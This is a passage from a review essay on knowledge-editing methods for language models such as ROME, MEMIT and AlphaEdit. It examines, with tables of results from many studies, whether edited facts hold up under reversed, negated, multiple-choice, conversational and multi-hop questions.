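This helps most when edits accumulate. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, made in successive batches, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edits with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. But AlphaEdit reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects from 89.5% to 67.9%. This may be because the rule protects one layer's output for a sample of keys, which may not cover the test subjects' keys well.

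*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same editing scores as the original and then extended the tests. Performance held up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Many edits also made models worse at general tasks and at refusing unsafe requests, and AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families. Ren and colleagues offer one explanation for such damage. A layer's output normally varies very little in some directions, so even a small edit can be large compared with the usual signal there.

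MEMIT and AlphaEdit can write many facts with less damage, but like ROME, they write a new value for a subject's key.

### Asking the question in reverse

Suppose someone asks the edited model, "Which famous tower is in Rome?" The layer now receives the key for Rome instead of the key for the Eiffel Tower. If s(k) is close to 0 for Rome's key, the layer's output is almost the same as before the edit. The model can use the new fact once the words "Eiffel Tower" appear, but nothing in the edit makes it produce those words. ROME is specific for the same reason. Its change is confined to one key, so the layer's output for the Louvre also stays about the same.

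Meng and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed sentence, so changing both takes two edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* makes the same point about Tim Cook and the CEO of Apple.

The tower question is a poor test because Rome has other famous towers, and an edited model could name one of them without contradicting the edit. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used relations that have a single correct answer in reverse. For instance, they edited a model to say that Paris is the capital of England, then asked it for the capital of England, where the required answer was Paris. They kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original answer, here London. They applied each edit separately, so damage accumulated over many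 edits cannot explain the results. The table shows how often LLaMA-3-8B gave the required answer.

| Method | Original direction | Reversed open question | Reversed yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The weight edits did better on the yes-or-no question, whether the capital of England is Paris, than on the open question, possibly because the yes-or-no question names the edited subject.

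Xu and colleagues checked whether scores near zero hid partial progress, such as Paris becoming almost as probable as London, and found none. After most weight edits, the required answer was no more probable than before, or even less probable, and the probability of the original answer hardly changed. The same model could often answer the reversed question when the new fact was in its prompt, so a general inability to reverse statements does not explain its failures after weight edits.

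Ordinary training can produce the same weakness. Berglund and colleagues found that models finetuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that require "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. But *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for ordinary knowledge. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, a difference of about 9 percentage points, while the gap for AlphaEdit's edits was more than 97 points. The studies used different models and questions, and many ordinary facts probably appear in both directions in training data. Still, an implanted fact that fails in reverse does not behave like most of the model's ordinary knowledge, so it is fair to count the failure against the edit.

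*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from a list of answers. So for ordinary facts, the reversed link often seems to exist even when the model fails to recall it. The unchanged probabilities after weight edits suggest that the edits did not create such a link.

More recent work has looked for ways to make edits hold when the question is reversed. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) attributes success to the way a model represents relations internally, which would mean that some models are easier to edit consistently than others. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with models that fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Even in these models, an update fitted to one key can fail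 when the question is reversed, and the paper proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement. That would fix this failure by writing the second association as well, but it wouldn't show that the model had inferred one from the other.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in the middle layers, and found that ROME's edits generalised best there. This seemed to confirm causal tracing, but they had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for each fact separately.

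*Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and then edited each one at different layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If an edit has to reach the place where a fact is stored, it should work best at layers where tracing finds a strong effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

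ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This may have left little for tracing to explain, but such near-uniform success is itself a problem for the idea that the right location matters. Tracing also hardly helped to predict success when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, or when they used a second model and a second dataset. The same was true for erasing or strengthening a fact, where knowing its location might seem more useful. Across all the tasks and methods they tried, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in success.

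They suggest this happens because each layer adds to a running representation, so a large enough change at one layer can override what several others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Successfully editing an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention module, is equally poor evidence that the edited information is located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes attempts to control a model's truthfulness by editing a single head. Editing worked essentially as well as possible for five of 24 randomly chosen heads, but none of the five stood out when the researchers probed the heads for information about truth. Being able to treat a weight matrix as a memory is not strong evidence that it stores facts either, since the mathematics applies to any linear transformation. *Locating and Editing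 Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME's equation to several matrices in Mamba, which is not a transformer.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

Dai and colleagues made a stronger claim about location, that a single fact depends on two to five individual neurons, the smallest computing units in a feed-forward module. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the name "knowledge neuron thesis" for the general view that feed-forward weights store facts as keys and values, and they count ROME as a version of it.

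They first asked whether the search for knowledge neurons finds only knowledge. When they applied it to grammar in BERT, an older language model, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less probable. It also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often appears with plural ones, so the neuron seemed to track which words occur together as well as the grammatical rule. Switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form.

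The grammar neurons were in the same layers as those found for facts, and the effects were about equally concentrated. This weakens the case for a special store of facts, but it does not show that facts are absent, because a network could hold both facts and grammar in the same weights.

Their tests of ROME are more directly relevant to belief. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still associated "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. It also still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but this is weaker evidence because one city could be the capital of two countries. Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

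Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward modules store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This description fits the toothache edit well, since a change in what the model believed about toothache should also have changed its advice about tooth pain. But in the Curie example, the edited model wrote about physicians and vaccines, which were not in the editing prompt. So ROME can connect a subject to a range of related ideas, though the connection often depends on the subject's exact name.

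### What it means to say that a fact has a location

Causal tracing shows that activations at a certain point carry information the model uses to answer, and editing shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer. Neither experiment establishes that the fact is in those weights, which would mean that the model relies on them for this fact and would lack it without them.

Defenders of ROME can reply that the original claim was more modest and concerned a type of module, a range of layers and a position in the sentence. Meng and colleagues conjectured from the start that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle layers, so they would expect edits to succeed at several of those layers. Hase and colleagues agree that tracing was informative about the position, because ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens. They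 also regard tracing as a reasonable way to find where activations carry a fact, which they treat as a different question from where best to change it.

The reply is weaker for edits outside the middle layers. ROME also succeeded at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, and the finetuning experiments described earlier succeeded at nearly all of 160 locations in another model. Niu and colleagues still expect a better understanding of the mechanism to improve editing, but they think researchers will have to study the whole circuit that produces an answer, including attention. For the Eiffel Tower, that circuit would have to include whatever still leads the model from "Paris" to the tower after ROME has changed the route from the tower's name.

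## Asking for an edited fact in other ways: negation, true or false, multiple choice and conversation

ROME and its successors write a new value for a subject's name, which makes the new answer more likely whenever that name appears. Someone who believed the new fact would also pay attention to the rest of the sentence. They could say what is not true when asked, recognise the fact in a list, and reply to a friend who doubted it, but efficacy scores don't measure any of these abilities.

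### Finishing a sentence with "is not"

One CounterFact item changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. The edited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues use this example to illustrate a failure they found across many edits.

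They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They repeated the experiment with negated edits, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English". After each set of edits, they gave the model both the plain and the negated prompts and counted how often it produced exactly the target word, here "English". The table shows the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B. When only one of the edit and the prompt contains "not", a lower score is better.

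| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The last column shows the most damaging result. An edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English made the model say that it is. An unedited model would rarely say this, because CounterFact's targets are improbable before editing.

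The second column is harder to interpret. A model that still held the old fact might well finish "is not" with "English", because the old fact makes that sentence true. Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models finish the negated prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 69.4% comes from the edit. Either way, a model that believed the new fact would be more likely to write "not French" than "not English".

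Liu and colleagues write that every method collapsed on every dataset, but their own figures for WikiCounterfact do not fit this. On that dataset, Llama gave the new answer to only 4.2% to 8.2% of negated prompts and Qwen to 2.2% to 14.8%, depending on the method. The edits also succeeded less often on plain prompts there, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference from the other datasets. By a looser measure, however, the edits still affected the negated prompts. After MEMIT edited Llama, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 80.3% of them, although the model usually produced some third continuation. A model that believed the new fact should have favoured the old answer on these prompts.

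### Why the "not" comes too late

As with the Eiffel Tower, the edit acts at the subject's name, before the model, reading from left to right, has reached the rest of the sentence. The prompts ending in "is" and "is not" are identical up to "Darrieux", so the new value enters the computation in the same form for both. Any difference must arise later, when attention brings in the words at the end.

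The editing procedure does not encourage the model to make this distinction, because the search for the new value rewards the target word after the editing prompt and never penalises it after a prompt where it would be wrong. Liu and colleagues compare this with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a small, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon. A search for the easiest way to produce "English" may likewise find a shortcut from the name to that word that works largely regardless of the words between them.

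However, the order of reading cannot be the whole explanation. The model also has to retrieve an ordinary fact about Darrieux before it reaches the "not", and on WikiCounterfact the same methods usually avoided the target after "is not", so the later layers can evidently use the word in some cases. Perhaps they fail when an edit makes the target so likely that a "not" makes no practical difference. The lower plain scores on WikiCounterfact fit this idea, but the experiment did not test it.

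### Judging the new fact true or false

In a second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and told the model to act as a strict fact-checker, answering only "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. The statement contains both the subject's name and the target word, so the model doesn't have to recall anything. But the correct answer is a word the edit never trained it to produce.

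On Multi-CounterFact, MEMIT's efficacy on Qwen2.5-7B was 93.4%, but the edited model labeled only 37.3% of the new statements true. On WikiCounterfact and MQuAKE, it labeled fewer than 15% true. On Multi-CounterFact, Llama labeled 64.6% of the new statements true after editing with MEMIT and 76.5% after editing with AlphaEdit, but on MQuAKE it labeled only about a third true with either method.

These scores are somewhat too low because of how the researchers selected items. They left out items that the model called true both before and after the edit, since the edit deserves no credit for those, but they kept items that went from "true" to "false". An item that the unedited model already accepted could therefore count against the edit but never for it. It is unclear how many such items there were, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as Qwen's.

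An unedited model's answers also depend on the form of the question. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 factual questions that each of three models had answered wrongly, with a separate set for each model, and then edited in the correct answers. Before any edit, the models already got some of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions right. After the edits, the average score on rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions rose only slightly or even fell, except when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt. Inconsistency between question forms is therefore not specific to edited facts, but the edits did little to reduce it.

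### Choosing the new answer from a list

Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for when an edited model writes the new answer but fails to choose it from a list. In their example, a model initially places Superman in the wrong fictional universe, New Gods. After the edit, it writes "DC Universe" when asked, but still picks "New Gods" when given both options.

They made 1,000 edits of this kind to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each replacing one of the model's own answers with the correct one. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to compute its weight updates, and UltraEdit, which needs no training of its own. The first two columns give efficacy with and without teacher forcing.

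| Method | Writes new answer, with teacher forcing | Writes new answer, without teacher forcing | Picks new answer from list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.74% | 18.10% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16% | 78.00% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.60% | 72.50% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.88% | 58.50% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit fit the description of surface compliance well. RLEdit's edits made the new answer much more probable than the old one on average, yet the model chose it less than half the time. Gu and colleagues write that both methods scored below the unedited model, but the figures in the table are slightly above it. The difference is too small to matter much, because the unedited model picked the new answer in roughly 38% to 41% of cases when the researchers varied the wording and order of the two options. A score of 37.3% or 41.9% is therefore hard to tell apart from no edit.

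AlphaEdit changes weights in the same way as the methods that failed the negation test, and Liu and colleagues found that its edits failed that test too. Yet on the same Llama model and the same dataset, ZsRE, its edits carried over to 70.9% of the true-or-false questions and 79.4% of the multiple-choice ones. A bare link from a name to a word would not obviously help a model choose between the letters A and B. However, the edits in the multiple-choice test had the advantage that the new answers were true and may have fitted other things the model knew.

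*EtCon* (2025) adds a second stage of training after the edit, meant to bring what the model freely writes into line with the fact the edit stored in its weights. The extra training made the new facts more usable, but it could not repair a model whose general abilities had already been ruined by editing with AlphaEdit.

### Contrary passages and repeated edits

Gu and colleagues then placed short passages before the multiple-choice question. One question was who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The unedited model's answer is "Aubert", and the edit changes this to the correct answer, John Russell Hind. A passage could support Aubert, support Hind, credit a third astronomer called Karl Ludwig Harding, or be about something unrelated, such as a country house in Scotland. The table shows how often the model picked the new answer.

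| Method | No passage | Supports old answer | Supports new answer | Supports a third answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% | 31.5% | 17.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 53.6% | 69.4% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% | 30.1% | 20.0% |

AlphaEdit's success rate fell almost to zero when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. The edited model chose the new answer even less often than the unedited model did under the same conditions, which suggests that the edit had made it more sensitive to the text in its prompt. But the prompt told the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, so following the passage was reasonable.

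The researchers also tested the effect of editing the same 1,000 facts repeatedly. The first round of edits set the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the correct ones. The model edited with AlphaEdit picked the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% after the third. The figure fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit.

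Gu and colleagues conclude that each edit leaves a residue that interferes with later ones. Another possible explanation is general damage from the number of edits, since the three rounds total 3,000. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit held up to about that number, which makes general damage less likely, but a run with 3,000 edits to different facts would test this more directly. If there is a residue, new edits don't fully replace the earlier answers, which still affect the result.

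### When a user doubts the answer

Conversation tests whether an edited model keeps its new answer over several turns while other topics come up. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to implant 50 false facts in Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time. They had GPT-4 play a user who approached each fact through related topics without giving away the new answer, and human readers checked the transcripts. In 38% of the conversations, the model went back to the old answer. In another 22%, it took back the new answer without settling on either.

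One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*. When the user brought up Dawkins's profession, the model correctly called him a biologist, then gave a confused account of the book and withdrew its claim. This looks like a failed edit, but a false fact conflicts with other facts stored in a model, and withdrawing it because of the conflict may be good reasoning. The rational Tom in Dennett's story did roughly the same when he heard himself mention a brother. Other transcripts are harder to defend this way. The model made things up in 78% of them, and in one it listed China among the countries that border the United Kingdom, "across the Pacific Ocean".

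Ma and colleagues also wrote two prompts that challenge the new answer. One only expresses doubt, while the other rejects the answer and suggests the old one. After edits with ROME or MEMIT, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave the new answer to almost every plain prompt on CounterFact. When challenged, it mentioned the new answer in 16.9% of cases after ROME's edits and 24.2% after MEMIT's. The 13-billion-parameter version mentioned it more often, in 44.8% and 58.7% of cases.

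After ROME's edits, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the old answer in 40.7% of its replies. This may not mean that the old facts had survived the edits. The unedited model had given the old answer to only 31.8% of the plain prompts, or 57.0% when the prompts included worked examples, so many of the edits had replaced facts that it barely knew. In some of the apparent reversions, the model may have been repeating a name that the user had just supplied.

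The wording of these challenges causes another problem. *SAKE* (2025), which reuses both prompts, notes that the milder one is repetitive and often makes models simply repeat their input, which doesn't show that they have changed their minds. This repetition probably explains why, in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026), edits to LLaMA2-7B survived the mild doubt less often than the explicit objection: 12% versus 54% of cases for MEMIT, and 3% versus 41% for ROME.

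Cao and colleagues also propose a method that leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's activations whenever a detector recognises a prompt about the edited fact. On LLaMA2-7B, this kept the new answer in 100% of cases under the mild doubt and 97% under the explicit objection. These scores are not good evidence of belief, because the method imposes the new answer on every prompt the detector recognises. Dennett's remark that a conviction no evidence could affect would be an obsession applies here. Ideally, a model would keep its answer when told only "you're wrong" but change it when given good reasons, and a single robustness score cannot measure the two separately.

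How well an edit holds up under objections also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues followed each corrected answer with up to ten rounds of objections such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong", and counted how often the model answered "Yes", meaning that it stood by the correction. With Llama2-7B, every editing method did much worse as the rounds went on. With Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, edits made by ROME and MEMIT held almost steady through all ten rounds. The collapse that Ma and colleagues observed may therefore have much to do with Llama-2, the only family of models they edited. The better results call for caution, because Huang and colleagues' edits were true, so the model had less reason to reject them, and because a model inclined to say "Yes" to anything would also score well.

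Edits to what a model says about a person's opinions show a similar weakness. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, a paper from 2026, describes 200 three-turn conversations. In one, the edited model says that Donald Trump regards abortion as a woman's unrestricted right. The user replies that Trump is widely known to have opposed this, and then refers to extensive news coverage. The edited answers became less consistent with each turn. The paper attributes this to the edits having used single, neutral questions, which did not prepare the model for a hostile conversation.

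### Mentioning the old answer

Merely mentioning the old answer in a question can make an edited model return to it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited models to name Donald Trump as president of the United States in place of Joe Biden. The model said Trump when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before the same prompt. The researchers call an edit superficial if it works on the plain prompt but fails after such a prefix.

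The three prefixes were a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on prompts based on CounterFact.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
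| AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |

These rates don't measure how often a casual mention of the old answer would undo an edit, because the test set includes only prompts already known to cause reversions. Xie and colleagues edited the model with ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, and kept the prompts that made at least one of the edited models revert. They did not use AlphaEdit to select prompts, so its 72.53% does not come from picking out its own failures, but the rate on unselected prompts could still be much lower.

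Xie and colleagues compared the model's activations with and without the prefix. In the earlier layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's name, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. The old answer overtook it only in later layers, where certain attention heads added information about the old answer at the end of the prompt. After ROME's edits, switching off the most prominent of these heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57.17% to 35.58% and raised the new answer's from 16.49% to 20.71%.

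These heads could be retrieving the old fact from a part of the network that the edit did not reach, or they could be copying the word "Biden" from the prefix. Both processes would make the old answer more probable, so switching off the heads would make it less probable either way. Xie and colleagues did not report a test that could separate the two, such as repeating a third politician's name instead. If the model then answered with that name, its return to Biden would be weak evidence that the old fact had survived.

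### Whether giving way rules out belief

Ma and colleagues ran part of the missing control. They placed the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed, before the plain prompt. The edited 7-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in 26.3% of cases after ROME's edits and 14.5% after MEMIT's, compared with about 2% for both methods when the prompt was a simple paraphrase with no profile. Copying can't explain the increase. A French actress's profile contains many hints about her mother tongue, so the model may have inferred the old answer from related facts. If so, those facts still supported the old answer, much as Tom's memories of his family still supported the belief that he was an only child.

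In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the new answer was most vulnerable to a passage supporting the old one, which lowered AlphaEdit's score by about 73 percentage points. A passage supporting a third answer lowered it by about 26 points, and an unrelated passage by 10.

Language models can also abandon unedited answers when contradicted. They tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and a passage can be even more persuasive than a user. When Gu and colleagues gave the unedited model a passage supporting the correct answer, it chose that answer 88.5% of the time, up from 33.7%, which means it abandoned most of its original answers. If changing an answer after reading a contrary passage were enough to rule out belief, the model would not have believed those original answers either.

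The comparison is not quite a fair test of ordinary knowledge, because the unedited model's answers in this test were mistakes. The researchers had kept only those that the model repeated after reading a passage supporting them, which is a weak check. A model that easily changes its answer from "Aubert" when challenged might still give the same answer about the Eiffel Tower's location. Testing this would require challenging the model in the same words on implanted facts and on well-known ordinary facts that it states with equal confidence.

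The negation and true-or-false tests avoid most of these difficulties, since nobody argues with the model or mentions the old answer. When a Qwen model writes "English" and then rejects the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, pressure can't explain the failure, so it is stronger evidence against belief than giving up the new answer in conversation. AlphaEdit's edits to Llama had more mixed results. On Multi-CounterFact and ZsRE, the model recognised most of the new facts as true but usually gave the new answer even after "is not". On WikiCounterfact it recognised most of them and rarely made that mistake, while on MQuAKE it did badly on both tests.

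## Edited facts as steps in multi-hop reasoning

The tests so far have mostly asked an edited model for the new fact itself, in one form or another. People also use their beliefs to answer other questions. Someone who knew that Rishi Sunak was married to Akshata Murty, and learned in 2022 that he had become British prime minister, could name the prime minister's wife. Suppose an edit makes a model name Sunak as prime minister instead of Boris Johnson. If the model still names Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, it has the new association but lacks one of the most obvious beliefs that should come with it.

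### The prime minister's wife

The example comes from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a test set built to measure this failure. The researchers took chains of two, three or four linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about each chain. To answer "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", a model has to identify the country's head of government and then that person's spouse. The researchers then edited one or more facts in the chain so that the correct answer changed.

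Most of the edits are invented, and some are very odd. One pair makes James Watt the creator of the film robot WALL-E and moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for the university, so the employer of WALL-E's creator should now have its headquarters in Beijing instead of Emeryville. A separate part of the test set uses real changes, which the researchers found by comparing Wikidata from April 2021, when Johnson was prime minister, with Wikidata from April 2023, when Sunak was.

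Zhong and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J and kept only chains whose unedited facts the model could recall one by one. A model passed if it correctly answered at least one of the three versions of a question. The table shows GPT-J's results on the invented edits. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes.

| Method | New facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, written steps |
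|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

### How much of the failure to blame on the edit

The control, in the first row of the table, is unedited GPT-J. It could recall every fact in these chains and still failed most of the multi-hop questions, so the later failures can't all be blamed on the edits.

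If edited chains worked as well as ordinary ones whenever the model could recall every fact in them, the model would have answered about 84.6% × 40.5% ≈ 34% of the questions after ROME's edits. It answered 7.4%, and the shortfall of about 27 percentage points is a rough estimate of the extra failure. For MEMIT, the expected score is 37% and the shortfall is 30 points.

These estimates may be too high. Newspapers often described Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife, so a model could learn that answer directly, without connecting two facts. Answers learned this way raise the unedited model's score, but a model can't have learned them for an invented fact. Still, it is a problem if the model keeps giving the old answer after the edit, because a model that believed Sunak was prime minister would stop giving it.

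### RippleEdits and recent scores

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, looked more broadly at what an edit should change. They called the further changes that it implies its ripple effects, and their test set, RippleEdits, contains six types of test:

- In some two-hop questions the edited fact comes first, as in the question about the prime minister's wife.
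- In other two-hop questions it comes second, as in "Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands?"
- Subject aliasing uses another name for the subject, such as "Britain" for "the United Kingdom".
- Logical generalization covers relations with fixed rules. If an edit gives a man a new wife, she should have him as her husband.
- Relation specificity checks that other facts about the subject, such as Britain's capital, stay the same.
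- Preservation applies where a relation allows several answers. A person who gains a sister should keep the siblings they already had.

Both test sets contain only questions with definite answers, so they leave out consequences that are only probable and rough numerical estimates that depend on the new fact. Cohen and colleagues found that the leading editing methods often failed, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. Later papers disagree about which tests are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that models do worst on two-hop questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, says they do worst on logical generalization.

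In more recent tests, two-hop questions were harder than logical generalization, but preservation was harder still for three of the four methods in the table below. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 839 edits from RippleEdits to LLaMA3-8B, ten at a time. Their own method, JNO, computes the new values for a fact and its consequences together and is designed to limit disturbance to facts that should stay the same.

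| Test | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96.3% | 95.2% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 58.3% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Two-hop questions | 37.3% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2% | 61.1% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 43.5% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 36.1% | 37.6% | 41.4% | 63.8% |

These scores probably overstate how well the model reasons from its edits. The researchers generated consequences of each new fact in advance and, with every method, wrote them into the model along with the fact itself. A correct answer about the prime minister's wife could come from one of these extra edits rather than from inference. Even so, the model answered fewer than half of the two-hop questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit. A changed answer also doesn't always reflect a logical connection.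 In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found that an edit's side effects are largest on facts with similar internal representations, even when the facts are unrelated.

Other recent scores are much lower. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked it two-hop questions from the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. It answered 8.4% correctly after MEMIT's edits and 8.6% after AlphaEdit's. On MQuAKE's invented edits, it scored 6.8% and 7.0%, about the same as GPT-J in 2023. It scored much higher on MQuAKE's real changes, at 44.1% and 42.0%. But those changes happened between 2021 and 2023, and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so its training data probably already included many of them.

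### Why the layer matters

One explanation for these failures comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which studied unedited models. A model that answers immediately must retrieve both facts in a single pass through its layers. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the early layers identify the performer as John Lennon, and only then do later layers look for his wife, Yoko Ono. If the fact about his wife is available only in the early layers, the model has already passed them by the time it needs the fact.

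The same could happen to an edit. Suppose ROME has changed layer 5 so that it returns Sunak when it receives the key for the United Kingdom. The edit's usefulness then depends on the question:

1. "Who is married to the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" names the country. Layer 5 can supply Sunak early, and later layers can look up his wife.
2. "Who heads the government of the country where Big Ben stands?" does not name the country. If the network needs until layer 10 to work out that Big Ben is in the United Kingdom, layer 5 never receives the right key, and the edit has no effect.

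He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by using ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths. They used 240 two-hop questions in which the edited fact came first and 359 in which it came second, with a prompt that encouraged the model to answer without writing out steps. "Recalled" in the table means the model gave the new fact when asked for it directly in a reworded question.

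| Layers edited | Edited fact first: recalled | Edited fact first: two-hop correct | Edited fact second: recalled | Edited fact second: two-hop correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Questions in which the edited fact is the second step give better evidence for the layer-order explanation. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the new fact much harder to recall directly, yet two-hop accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0%, as the explanation predicts. When the edited fact was the first step, early edits did better, which also fits the explanation. But direct recall fell so steeply for edits to later layers that this alone could account for much of the decline in two-hop accuracy.

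Layer order cannot explain all of these failures, though. An edit at layer 5 is well placed for the question about the prime minister's wife. After such edits, GPT-J recalled each of the two facts separately more than 90% of the time, but combined them correctly in only 28.3% of cases. Some of the remaining failures probably occur because two-hop questions are difficult even for unedited models.

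### Writing the fact into several layers

If the best layer to edit depends on the question, one remedy is to write the fact into several layers. An earlier method, IFMET, edits both shallow and deep layers for this reason. He et al. made separate ROME edits at up to six layers and combined them in one model, which raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% with layer 5 alone to 31.6%.

All of this gain came from questions in which the edited fact came second, where the correct answer is the edit's own target. In the Big Ben example that answer is "Sunak", so a model that gave "Sunak" too often would also score well. Some results suggest that this happened. With six layers edited, accuracy on neighbouring subjects in CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's writing became much more repetitive. When the edited fact came first, so that the correct answer was some other name, editing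 six layers did slightly worse than editing one.

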